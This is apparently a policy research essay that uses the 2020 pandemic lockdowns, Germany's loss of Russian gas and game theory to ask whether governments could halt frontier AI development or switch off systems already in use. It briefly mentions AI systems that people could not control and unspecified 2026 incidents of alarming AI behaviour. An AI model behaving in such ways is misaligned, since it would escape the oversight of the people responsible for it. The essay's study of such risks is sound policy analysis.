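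Meatpacking is the best evidence from 2020 that dependence can protect a dangerous industry. The federal government intervened to keep plants open while it was urging people to keep their distance, although the deaths were already visible. But the food supply also survived the temporary loss of a fifth of meat production, and most plants were back to normal by June. It is also hard to separate dependence from lobbying, since the companies lobbied largely by telling officials that the country depended on them, an argument AI companies could use too.

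### Why GDP share is a poor measure of dependence

Hulten's theorem, published in 1978, gives economists a reason to treat size as a measure of importance. According to the theorem, in an efficient economy a small change in an industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's sales divided by GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4 percent of GDP and its productivity falls by 1 percent, total output falls by about 0.04 percent. Sales include what the industry sells to other industries, so these ratios sum to more than 100 percent across the economy, unlike shares of value added.

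The theorem works because prices reflect what the last unit of something is worth. In a competitive market, businesses buy electricity until one more unit is worth only what it costs. The price therefore measures what they would lose by having slightly less electricity, but it is almost no guide to what they would lose by having none.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) illustrates this with Walmart and American electricity production, each of which had sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP. Shoppers who lost Walmart could go to other shops, while a long power cut would stop most of the economy. Yet according to the theorem, equal shocks to the two would do equal damage.

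Baqaee and Farhi proved that Hulten's theorem is only a first approximation, which can be badly wrong for large shocks. The size of the error depends on how easily producers can replace lost inputs, which industries supply which others, and whether workers and equipment can move to where the shortage is. When an input is hard to replace, scarcity raises its price so much that buyers spend a larger share of their money on it, and each further unit lost reduces output by more than the one before. Allowing for this raised the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output.

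Losing an entire industry is also different from losing one company in it. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to complement each other, whereas companies within an industry tend to be substitutes. If a government shut down one AI developer, its customers could move to another, so the disruption would be a poor guide to what would happen if every developer's models disappeared at once.

### What happens when half of an input disappears

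A standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, shows how much replaceability matters. Suppose the economy makes its output from one input, which accounts for a share *a* of spending, and from everything else. If a fraction *k* of the input remains and everything else is unchanged, output as a proportion of its original level is

Y = [a × k^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ−1))

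σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with others. At σ = 0, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, so losing half of any input halves output. At σ = 1, the formula simplifies to k^a, and the input's share of spending stays constant however scarce the input becomes. Above 1, producers can easily replace the input with others.

Halving an input with a 2 percent share lowers output by 1.4 percent when σ = 1, because 0.5^0.02 is 0.986. When σ = 0.1, the same cut lowers output by 24 percent. The exponent on *k* is then −9, and 0.5^−9 is 512, so the bracket is 0.02 × 512 + 0.98, or 11.22. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.764.

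| Input's share of spending | Output lost at σ = 2 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 24% |
| 20% | 11% | 13% | 40% |

Losing half of a small input that is hard to replace reduces output about twice as much as losing half of an easily replaced input ten times its size. For tiny shocks, the elasticity makes almost no difference, as Hulten's theorem implies. If only 1 percent of the smaller input disappears, output falls by about 0.02 percent at all three elasticities.

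Size still matters in this example, because at any given elasticity, losing a larger input does more economic damage. This supports the claim that an industry becomes progressively harder to halt as it grows, other things being equal. But the industries that governments closed in 2020 differed greatly from those they exempted in ways other than size.

The formula applies one elasticity to a whole bundle of inputs, a weakness that became obvious during the lockdowns. A steelworks needs ore immediately but can manage for months without management consultants. In *In and out of lockdown*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) argue that standard production functions, at least in their simplest forms, are inadequate for shocks like the lockdowns. An earlier paper, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), used a survey to separate each industry's critical inputs from the rest, and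 assumed that only a shortage of critical inputs would stop production.

In one of that paper's simulations of Britain, the information technology industry ended up producing less when customers elsewhere kept spending than when their demand collapsed, because it quickly ran out of electronic hardware. Pichler and colleagues also found that output multipliers, a common measure of how much activity an industry generates among its suppliers, were only mildly useful for predicting the damage from a shock. To predict the effects of an AI shutdown, a government would therefore need to know which organisations would have to stop work without AI, as well as the industry's size and its purchases from suppliers.

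### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's reliance on Russian energy tested these ideas in 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany bought 55 percent of its gas from Russia and got about 30 percent of its energy from Russian fuels. Its gas, oil and coal imports from all countries cost only about 2.5 percent of national spending. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, responded to the idea of giving up Russian gas by asking, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?"

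Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, predicted that a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by between 0.5 and 3 percent. They assumed that Germany could replace Russian oil and coal, and some of the gas, but would still have 30 percent less gas. Most studies put the short-run elasticity for gas and energy between 0.15 and 0.25. Bachmann and colleagues used 0.1 to be cautious, which gave a loss of about 2.2 percent of GDP. They rejected an elasticity of zero as inconsistent with the evidence, because some users can always switch fuels, turn down the heating or import goods that take a lot of gas to make.

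They also found a way to check a forecast without knowing the elasticity. The loss is roughly the logarithmic cut in supply multiplied by the average of the input's share of spending before and after the cut. If gas imports rise from 1.2 to 4.8 percent of national spending after a 30 percent cut, the average share is 3 percent, the logarithmic cut is 0.36, and the loss is about 1 percent. Some opponents of an embargo forecast losses of 12 percent. On this approximation, for Germany to lose that much, imported gas would have to rise to more than half of national spending, unless other effects, such as a collapse in consumer demand, caused most of the loss.

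The German government chose to keep importing, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models. Russia then cut the supply, sharply from June 2022 and completely through the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann examined the result in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany found new suppliers and used about 20 percent less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 percent, but industry as a whole was hardly affected. GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, then shrank by 0.4 and 0.1 percent in the two winter quarters.

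Moll and Schularick were assessing their own work, since they had helped write the original forecast. They acknowledge that GDP growth can't be compared directly with that forecast, which estimated losses relative to a Germany that still had Russian gas. GDP growth also doesn't reflect some of the harm, since German real wages fell further in 2022 than in any year since at least 1950. Tarek Hassan, a conference discussant of the paper, praised the forecast but added that such models assume governments leave price signals intact (*Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan 2023). If Germany had held gas prices down for everyone, gas users would have had less reason to use less.

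Critics also said that Germany survived only because it had spent the summer filling its storage with Russian gas. Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian supplies had stopped in late March, storage would still have been about 25 percent full at the end of the following winter, instead of 65 percent.

The industry leaders who predicted disaster may have been right about their own factories. A glassmaker can convert a gas furnace to oil with some months' notice, as at least one German firm did, but not overnight. In the meantime, its customers can buy glass from abroad. Economists therefore expect an economy to adapt better than its individual factories, and better over a year than over a week. If AI systems follow the same pattern, a shutdown announced in advance would do much less economic damage, but the notice would also give developers time to evade it.

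Germany depended on Russian gas less than ministers feared, but its dependence still influenced policy. The government refused to give up the gas voluntarily, and Moll and colleagues believe it also took a softer line on other sanctions because it was afraid of losing the supply.

### What would AI users lose?

During a halt to training, hospitals, banks and armies could keep running the models they already had, so *k* would remain at 1 in the formula and the immediate loss to users would be zero at any elasticity. Some might even get more computing capacity, because chips built for training can often run finished models.

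Losses would build up later, as the improved models that businesses had planned for did not arrive. Existing models' information would go out of date unless users supplied newer material, and companies could fix the models' faults only as far as the rules allowed further training. Cybersecurity might suffer sooner, if defenders needed better models to keep up with attackers who ignored the halt.

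Some proposals go further. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until developers can show that progress is safe, which might take decades. They want governments to build the technical and legal machinery for this "off switch" in advance. A ban on deployment would test society's dependence on AI only if it withdrew systems already in use. If it just stopped companies from releasing new ones, users would again lose nothing they had.

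Halting development and switching off existing systems overlap somewhat. If developers use finished models to write code and plan experiments for the next generation, some inference is part of development. A government could forbid that use while letting a hospital run the same model, but it would need a way to tell the two uses apart.

It is hard to tell from statistics how badly firms, public services and armed forces would cope if AI models stopped running. Asking organisations whether they use AI would not settle the matter, because the answers would not distinguish those that depend on it from those that could manage without it. A law firm whose staff draft letters with a model can go back to drafting them unaided, but a company that has replaced its customer service staff with a model can't go back to human service until it has hired and trained new people.

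We could learn more from how customers react when models become more expensive. In the CES formula, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is also the elasticity of demand if other inputs and their prices stay the same. Doubling the price would halve use at σ = 1 but reduce it by only 7 percent at σ = 0.1. Total spending on AI has risen in recent years as prices have fallen, which would suggest a high elasticity if new customers had not been arriving at the same time. Customers who buy more of something as it gets cheaper may also still find it hard to give up suddenly.

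For now, the damage from halting AI would be limited by how recently the economy ran without it. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and hospitals, banks and armies functioned before then. Many of the people who did their jobs without it are still employed, so given a few months, people could probably take over much of the models' work. A sudden shutdown would be worse, particularly where software calls a model automatically and nobody is ready to take over. Replacing the models will also become harder as experienced staff retire and organisations lose their old procedures. Barnett considers this sort of dependence hard to reverse.

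With AI at about 0.8 percent of American GDP, the formula implies that losing half of all AI services would reduce output by about 0.5 percent if σ = 2 and about 16 percent if σ = 0.1. The calculation is crude, because it treats AI's share of value added as its share of spending on inputs and includes activity other than inference. A 16 percent loss also seems implausible for more than a brief period, since the economy managed without these services until recently. Even so, the wide range shows that a precise figure for AI's share of GDP is of little use without an estimate of how replaceable AI is.

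AI could also become very large while remaining fairly easy to replace. Systems that do the same work as human employees might account for an enormous share of GDP, but people could take back the work as long as they kept the skills. This resembles the input with a 20 percent share and an elasticity of 2, where losing half of the input reduces output by 11 percent. Losing all of it would reduce output by 36 percent, however, so a complete shutdown would still cause a large loss even if AI were replaceable.

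Governments would probably be most reluctant to switch off military systems. Both the American and Italian rules allowed defence work to continue during the pandemic, and under CISA's criteria, staff working on a defence contract at an AI company would have counted as essential. A government that ordered a general shutdown of AI inference would probably exempt its own armed forces, even if they relied on it very little.

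### Is there a dependence threshold?

The strict claim about size could be restated as a claim about dependence, that no government will shut down an industry once society depends on it enough. The lockdowns are evidence against a size threshold, but they are a much weaker test of this version because officials exempted the industries people needed most from the start.

Leaving those industries open doesn't prove that governments were *unable* to close them. Cutting off electricity or telephone networks would have done enormous harm and hardly slowed the virus, so no government had a reason to try. Finding a dependence threshold would require cases where an industry was both indispensable and dangerous to keep open. Meatpacking comes closest. The federal government chose to keep plants running, but it did so after heavy lobbying and on the basis of a disputed shortage, and local officials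 had been willing to close plants.

Governments closed some services that people depended on. They shut schools that working parents needed, many American states told hospitals to postpone treatment, and India suspended its passenger trains. People could partly replace these services or wait for them to resume, though often with serious hardship. If a dependence threshold exists, these services must have fallen below it, at least for closures that people expect to be temporary.

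Halting only the training of new models would avoid the problem, because the services that people depend on would keep running. Someone who believes in a dependence threshold can therefore consistently think that governments could impose such a halt even after AI had become as indispensable as electricity. Their case would be stronger against a plan to switch off existing systems, and it will grow stronger as organisations lose the ability to work without those systems. Ministers may also decide against a shutdown that the economy could survive, as Germany's did with Russian gas, if companies persuade them that it could not.

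## Would governments act on a danger that has not yet done visible harm?

When many leaders ordered lockdowns in 2020, they could see very little harm in their own countries. This weakens the objection that governments closed businesses because people were dying, while frontier AI has not killed people on anything like that scale. If governments acted only on harm they could already see, the lockdowns would give little reason to expect a halt to AI before a disaster.

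### How many people had died when leaders acted?

The table shows the deaths officials had announced by the day of each order. The true tolls were higher because few people could get tested, but leaders had only these numbers.

| Order | Deaths announced | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, national lockdown announced 9 March | 463 | 8 |
| California, 19 March | about 19 | 0.5 |
| New York State, 20 March | about 35 | 2 |
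| United Kingdom, 23 March | 335 | 5 |

Roughly 1,650 people die in the United Kingdom on an ordinary day. When Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the country to stay at home, the epidemic's total announced death toll was about a fifth of that. New York State's toll had passed 100 by the time its stay-at-home order took effect, two days after the governor signed it.

Italy is the best example of a government responding to harm at home. Hospitals in Lombardy, the region around Milan, were running out of intensive-care beds, and most of the dead had lived there. But the government also locked down Sicily and Calabria, where hardly anyone had died. California is the weakest example of a government responding to harm at home. The day before he ordered 40 million people to stay at home, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to President Trump that the state expected 56 percent of Californians to catch the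 virus within eight weeks. Denmark had recorded no deaths when it announced on 11 March that it would close its schools, and India locked down after about ten deaths.

So lockdowns were not simply a response to mass death at home, though most of these leaders had seen the harm elsewhere. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) reports 6,470 confirmed deaths worldwide as of 16 March, and people everywhere had watched news reports from hospitals in Wuhan and Lombardy. China is a partial exception because it sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, after 17 reported deaths, with no foreign outbreak to learn from. But its officials remembered the SARS epidemic of 2003, and Wuhan's hospitals were already filling up.

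Leaders had to rely on forecasts because deaths lag far behind infections. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that symptoms begin about five days after infection and that severely ill people enter hospital about five days later. If death follows ten days after that, the people dying today were infected 20 days ago. They also assumed that each infected person infects 2.4 others, with an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, so infections double about every five days and grow sixteenfold in 20 days. If 0.9 percent of infected people die, then for each death today, about 110 people had been infected 20 days ago and almost 1,800 have been infected by now. On these assumptions, about 600,000 people in Britain had already caught the virus when 335 had died.

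### What Report 9 predicted

The paper by Ferguson and colleagues is usually called Report 9 because it was the ninth in a series by the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team in London. The team's model simulated the populations of Great Britain and the United States person by person. Each simulated person could catch the virus at home, at school or work, or in the wider community. The team reduced contact between these people in various ways and recorded how many needed intensive care or died.

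The report compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic but let it continue until enough people were immune for it to die down. Suppression would shrink the epidemic by reducing the average number of people each patient infected to below 1.

| Scenario | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Best mitigation policy | about 250,000 |
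| Suppression with all four measures, over two years | 8,700 to 39,000 |

For the United States, the report predicted 2.2 million deaths without measures and 1.1 to 1.2 million with mitigation.

A rough calculation comes close to the 510,000 figure. In the model, 81 percent of about 65 million people caught the virus, which is 53 million infections. If 0.9 percent of those people died, there would be about 475,000 deaths. But Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario unlikely because people would probably change their behaviour even without orders, as many did. Since the scenario never arose, nobody can test the figure against the actual toll.

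The prediction for mitigation mattered more, because the British government was planning mitigation. The best version would have isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept people over 70 away from others. According to the model, this would halve the deaths and reduce peak demand for intensive care by two-thirds, but patients would still need at least eight times as many beds as hospitals could provide.

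Suppression could prevent most of the deaths, but only if governments kept reimposing it until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more. With all four measures (isolation of the sick, household quarantine, school and university closures, and distancing by everyone), distancing would have to be in force about three-quarters of the time. Ferguson and colleagues did not analyse the economic and ethical consequences of this, although they expected them to be enormous.

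### Did the forecast change policy?

People often credit Report 9 with the British lockdown. On the day it appeared, the government advised people to keep their distance from others, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. But Italy and Spain had already locked down. In Britain, according to the BBC, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in crises, had realised three days before the report that the virus was spreading much faster than it had thought. SAGE had also been looking at models from the team behind the report for weeks.

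Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led the Imperial team, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that his team gave SAGE a paper on 25 February that modelled closing schools and sharply reducing contact between people (Ferguson, 2023, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*). The team found that aggressive measures might stop the epidemic growing while they lasted, but that transmission would resume afterwards. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, worried that such measures would push the peak into the autumn or winter, when hospitals are busiest. SAGE therefore asked for modelling of policies that would flatten the first peak without causing a second.

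By early March, the models were projecting deaths and demand for hospital beds as well. They used a "reasonable worst case", in which about 1 percent of infected people died. According to SAGE's minutes for 3 March, the true rates of infection and death would probably be lower. But Ferguson thought 1 percent was likely, and later studies of the first wave found a rate close to that. He also thought hospitals would need several times their normal capacity even if the rate were only 0.4 percent.

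On 10 March, Ferguson asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He felt they were treating the projections as unlikely to come true. Later that day he emailed one of them that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, decide afterwards that its consequences were unacceptable, and have to change policy in the middle of a national crisis. The government changed policy within two weeks.

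Ferguson says that before 13 March he did not strongly advise suppression measures such as a lockdown, partly because he thought politicians should make that choice and partly because he doubted that a country could keep up such costly restrictions until a vaccine arrived.

Ferguson and colleagues explain in Report 9 why the advice had changed. They now expected twice as many patients to need intensive care as Britain's earlier plans had assumed. They based this estimate on experience in Italy and Britain. The health service had also become more certain about how many extra beds it could open. The forecast that helped to produce the lockdown was therefore based partly on what was already happening in Italian hospitals.

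The report's effect is impossible to separate from that of rising case numbers, lockdowns abroad and the advice ministers had already received. Forecasts did influence the decision, since few people had yet died in Britain. But ministers had known of a similar forecast for weeks without acting as if it were true.

### What the inquiry found about delay

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its *Module 2 Report* on political decision-making in November 2025. She summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". All four knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus and a great many people would die. They failed to prepare, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was ready for a pandemic.

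According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that the existing approach risked overwhelming hospitals. The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that if the government had introduced voluntary measures sooner, a compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. It also found that none of the four governments had a plan for ending the lockdown when they imposed it.

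Whitty's caution is particularly relevant to AI because being the first to act on a forecast is uncomfortable, even when a dozen other countries face the same danger at the same time. The inquiry found that he did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment (tracing and isolating individual cases) and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic.

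Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, rejected the inquiry's account as a rewriting of history. He said the experts had been wrong about most of the big questions and had "advised against any serious restrictions". Ferguson's evidence supports part of this complaint, because SAGE discussed the timing of measures only in terms of mitigation until 13 March. In February, ministers had no scientific consensus for lockdown to follow.

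The inquiry's best-known finding is that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48 percent of the first wave's toll. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that the figure came from modelling by Ferguson's own team, and that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. The size of the effect is at least plausible. If infections double every five days, they multiply by about 2.6 in a week, so a lockdown seven days earlier would have begun with about 60 percent fewer infections. The BBC points out that the estimate covers only the first wave. Nobody knows whether an earlier lockdown would have reduced the 227,000 deaths recorded in the United Kingdom by 2023.

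### How AI differs

Governments making AI policy lack most of what they had in March 2020: an agreed measure of harm, a forecast they eventually trusted, a disaster to observe in another country, and a short delay between their decisions and the results.

Countries counted COVID-19 deaths and hospital beds, and people understood why these numbers mattered, even though officials argued about which deaths to attribute to the disease. Governments have no similar count for AI. They could track financial losses from AI-assisted fraud, jobs lost or breaches of computer security, but none of these would measure how close developers were to building a system that people couldn't control. Tests of what models can do are a better guide, but a model that scores well may do no harm.

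Forecasts of catastrophe from AI are also far less certain than Report 9. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 percent when another version of the question asked about such an outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, although this narrower event should be less likely. These answers are evidence of widespread worry, but they did not come from a model whose assumptions officials could check.

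A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts could settle such disagreements by talking. Specialists in AI risk debated the dangers for months with "superforecasters", people who have been very good at predicting world events. By the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Epidemiologists disagreed about COVID-19 too. Report 9 gave a range of 0.4 to 1.4 percent for the fatality rate, but Ferguson expected the health service to be overwhelmed even if the lowest figure was right.

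In one sense, the disagreement about AI needn't matter either. Jones valued a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 0.38 percent risk of death, the lower estimate, would be worth $38,000 per person. That is a very large sum across a whole country, though the risk is spread over most of a century. A minister who accepted this arithmetic would have good reason to act. But the British government's response in early March 2020 suggests that officials plan for the outcome they consider likely, and a 0.38 percent risk is easier to dismiss than a "reasonable worst case".

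If an AI catastrophe affects every country at once, none can watch it happen elsewhere before deciding whether to halt. Smaller accidents could serve as a warning, and in 2026 AI systems did behave in ways that alarmed governments. The outbreak in Lombardy was an early stage of what would happen in London, and anyone who accepted that British people catch viruses in the same way as Italians could predict the British epidemic. But a small AI accident is not an early stage of a large one, so to predict a catastrophe from it, an official has to accept a theory about the behaviour of much more capable systems.

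Report 9 predicted a delay of two to three weeks between new measures and a change in hospital numbers. Within a month of locking down, ministers could point to falling numbers. A successful halt to AI would produce no such evidence, because people would see no catastrophe whether the halt had prevented one or there had never been any danger. Even if a halt were easy to start, it would be hard to defend, especially if it lasted for years.

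Governments could still act on AI despite these differences, since they regularly spend money on dangers they have not experienced, such as nuclear accidents. But leaders in 2020 were extrapolating from a process that was already killing people, whereas people who want to halt AI are mostly asking governments to act on a prediction that something new in kind will happen. The lockdowns show that governments will impose drastic measures before many of their own citizens have died, but not that they will do so before anyone has died anywhere.

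### Would warnings be enough?

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, considered in 2020 how well governments would handle the gradual development of very powerful AI. Her post, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, uses an economic definition of "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That pace should give institutions time to learn from experience, respond to warnings and agree that there is a serious problem.

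Krakovna thought the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and most institutions had wasted them. Countries had learned from SARS, but the new virus spread through people without symptoms, so the old methods worked less well. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China and mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, and anyone who wanted to act early risked looking hysterical. She expected people to dismiss the dangers of AI in the same way until it was too late.

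Some readers thought this was too pessimistic. One replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the warning signs appeared years in advance. The reader also argued that engineers could find out what makes weaker systems behave dangerously and keep it out of stronger ones, whereas nobody could have stopped a new virus from emerging. If nobody could make powerful AI safe, countries might agree not to build it.

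Others objected that many of the failures in 2020 involved familiar problems, such as a shortage of masks, so understanding a problem early does not guarantee that institutions will solve it. The more optimistic reader accepted this and conceded that a danger that builds slowly might never produce the sense of crisis that finally made governments act. Another reader feared that AI risk would become a partisan issue, as the pandemic had.

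That concession considerably weakens the case for optimism. Governments did little in response to the warnings of February 2020, and acted when they faced an emergency with a deadline. If AI becomes more dangerous over several years, officials will have more time to prepare but may never face a deadline that forces them to decide.

Krakovna reviewed her post after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. She still agreed with it, but thought governments had generally responded to Omicron faster than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that limited AI disasters could teach institutions to respond to warnings, at least ones similar to those they had seen before.

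### Which comes first, public alarm or government action?

Some people who want to stop AI development expect public opinion to change very quickly. They think society may soon go from being too unconcerned to restrict AI to being so alarmed that destroying the most advanced AI chips seems moderate. They also expect that people who come to take the danger seriously will prefer a ban to complicated regulation, because a ban is simple to understand and doesn't require trusting experts or officials to get the details right. People who are unmoved by talk of extinction may still worry about their jobs, surveillance, or a world that has no need of them.

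Sceptics reply that widespread dislike of AI often changes nothing. Governments and companies have strong military and commercial reasons to continue developing it, and many voters don't trust the state to manage the economy, let alone to close one of its few fast-growing industries. Supporters of a halt answer that they are relying on politicians as well as public opinion. They expect public concern to persuade politicians that it is safe to say what some of them already think, and each politician who speaks out to make it easier for the next.

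Polls offer some support for both sides. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51 percent of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. Early in the pandemic, experts such as Ferguson were trying to alarm everyone else. With AI, the public is more worried than the experts, though about many things besides catastrophe, and ministers who ask specialists for advice may hear less worry than they hear from voters. In another American poll, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, 64 percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice. Both polls also predate the rapid progress and the incidents of 2026.

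The lockdowns may themselves have produced some of the public support for them. *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support for COVID-19 lockdown* (Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 212 people in the United Kingdom in June 2020, 150 of whom were surveyed again in December. Participants rated their agreement, from −5 to +5, with a group of statements, including one that COVID-19 must be serious because the country does not lock down for other illnesses. Average agreement was 3.0 in June and 2.6 in December. People who agreed more strongly also tended to support the lockdown more strongly. For its more popular measures, such as closing pubs, the correlation between agreement and support was 0.51 in June and 0.70 in December.

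Participants' view of the threat to the country predicted their support for the lockdown, but their fears for themselves and their families did not. Most also thought the lockdown had serious side effects, and on average participants judged its harm to individuals and to society to be greater than its benefits, even while supporting it. A poll that measures only support would not show these concerns.

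The sample was small and leaned left, and everyone answered after the first lockdown had begun. Someone who was simply convinced that the virus was dangerous might also agree that it "must be serious because" of the lockdown without having reasoned that way. And Americans began to avoid shops before their states issued any orders, so they must have judged the danger from other evidence, such as news from Italy or cases nearby. The survey makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a drastic policy convinces people of a danger.

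If Foad and colleagues are right, a government that halted AI might have much of the public's support afterwards, even if voters had shown little interest before. But until a government acts, the same tendency to judge a risk by the government's response works against a halt. Foad and colleagues compare this to climate change, where politicians held back for years because they saw no public demand for strong measures, while some of the public assumed the risk must be small because politicians were doing so little. People who see governments encouraging AI companies to build faster may draw the same conclusion about AI. In 2020, the news from Wuhan and Lombardy helped break that deadlock within weeks because it alarmed ministers and voters at the same time.

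## Does rivalry between states break the comparison?

A government that locked down in 2020 protected its own people whatever its neighbours did. Denmark, for example, closed its restaurants without waiting for Sweden. A government that halted AI alone might give up a technological lead and still suffer the catastrophe it feared, because a rival could build the dangerous system instead.

The problem of rivalry between states doesn't depend on AI's share of GDP, since two rivals with tiny AI industries would face it too. Rivalry therefore doesn't support the claim that AI can become too *large* to halt, but it might explain why governments that closed bigger industries in 2020 would refuse to halt AI.

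### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make the difference precise. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose a lockdown takes 3 units of welfare from a state, gives back 5 by preventing deaths at home, and gives its neighbour 1 because fewer infected travellers cross the border. If the neighbour stays open, the state gets 5 − 3 = 2 by locking down and 0 by staying open. If the neighbour locks down, the state gets 3 by locking down and 1 by staying open. Locking down is better by 2 either way, so the state doesn't need an agreement with its neighbour or even knowledge of the neighbour's plans.

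Now suppose that halting AI also costs each state 3 but brings each a benefit of 5 only if both halt, because either could build the catastrophic system. A state that continues alone takes a lead worth 4 from the state that halted. If both halt, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If only one halts, it gets −3 − 4 = −7 and the other gets 4. If both continue, each gets 0. Each state does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue, although both would have preferred the mutual halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

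The result changes if a lead in uncontrollable AI is worth nothing. A state that continues alone then gains nothing and takes nothing from its rival. If the rival halts, halting yields 2 and continuing yields 0. If the rival continues, halting yields −3, so continuing is better. This is an assurance game, in which each side halts if it trusts the other to halt.

The table shows one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones. "Acts" means locking down or halting AI.

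| | Epidemic | AI, lead worth 4 | AI, lead worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Only this state acts | 2 | −7 | −3 |
| Only the rival acts | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an assurance game, how much a state needs to trust its rival before halting depends on the value of the lead. If a lead is worth *L*, a state does better by halting when it thinks the probability that its rival will halt is above (3 + *L*)/5. This threshold is 60 percent when a lead is worth nothing and 80 percent when it is worth 1. If a lead is worth more than 2, a state does better by continuing even if it is certain that its rival will halt.

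Repetition can make cooperation easier to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states decide every year whether to continue the halt, and both abandon it for good if either breaks it. A state that cheats gains 4 once and nothing afterwards, while a state that keeps to the halt gets 2 every year. Cheating then leaves a state no better off as long as it values next year at least half as much as this one. However, this reasoning fails if a single year's lead is decisive, as people who expect AI to speed up its own development fear.

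The epidemic game also rests on the assumption that a lockdown's benefits at home exceed its cost. If a lockdown cost 5.5, the game would be another prisoner's dilemma, because a state would lose 0.5 by locking down alone and gain 0.5 if both did, but gain 1 by staying open while its neighbour locked down. Governments in 2020 evidently thought the benefits at home were large enough, since they locked down without a treaty. They could also close their borders to keep infections out, as New Zealand did. Closing a border would do little against AI because, as Barnett argues, a catastrophically dangerous system would threaten every country wherever it was built.

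### Copying and competing in 2020

Governments could lock down without one another's agreement, but they still copied one another. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when OECD members introduced measures such as closing schools and workplaces. About 80 percent introduced them within the same two weeks of March, although the epidemic was far more advanced in some countries than in others. Governments were strongly influenced by what other countries had already done. More democratic governments acted more slowly but followed other countries more closely.

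Copying is hard to separate from a shared reaction to the same news. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic two days after Italy announced its lockdown, and every government heard both announcements. But copying would also explain why some countries closed schools when they had hardly any cases.

In the epidemic game, governments have no reason to copy each other, because the payoff from locking down is higher by 2 whatever the neighbour does. Real governments probably had two other reasons to copy. A neighbour's lockdown was evidence that the danger was serious, since its officials might know more. Copying also protected politicians from blame. A minister who closes schools after ten other countries have done so is hard to accuse of panic, and one who alone keeps them open may be blamed for every death.

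Seeing other countries compete to attract data centres could encourage governments to join the race to develop AI. Ministers may conclude that the danger is small and the gains are large, and nobody is likely to blame them for doing what every rival does. They also have a reason to continue that was missing in 2020, which is that a state that halts AI while its rival continues falls behind.

If leaders came to think that a lead in AI was worthless, states could copy one another's restraint as they did with lockdowns, because each state that halted would make halting more attractive to the others. But in March 2020 a hesitant government could follow a dozen others, whereas the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI. Whichever of them halted first would bear the risk alone until the other responded.

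Governments did compete over scarce goods in 2020. The World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020) counted 80 countries and customs territories that by late April had restricted exports because of the pandemic, mostly exports of medical supplies such as masks. In August, Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine before completing large trials. In December, President Trump signed an order giving Americans priority for vaccines their government had bought.

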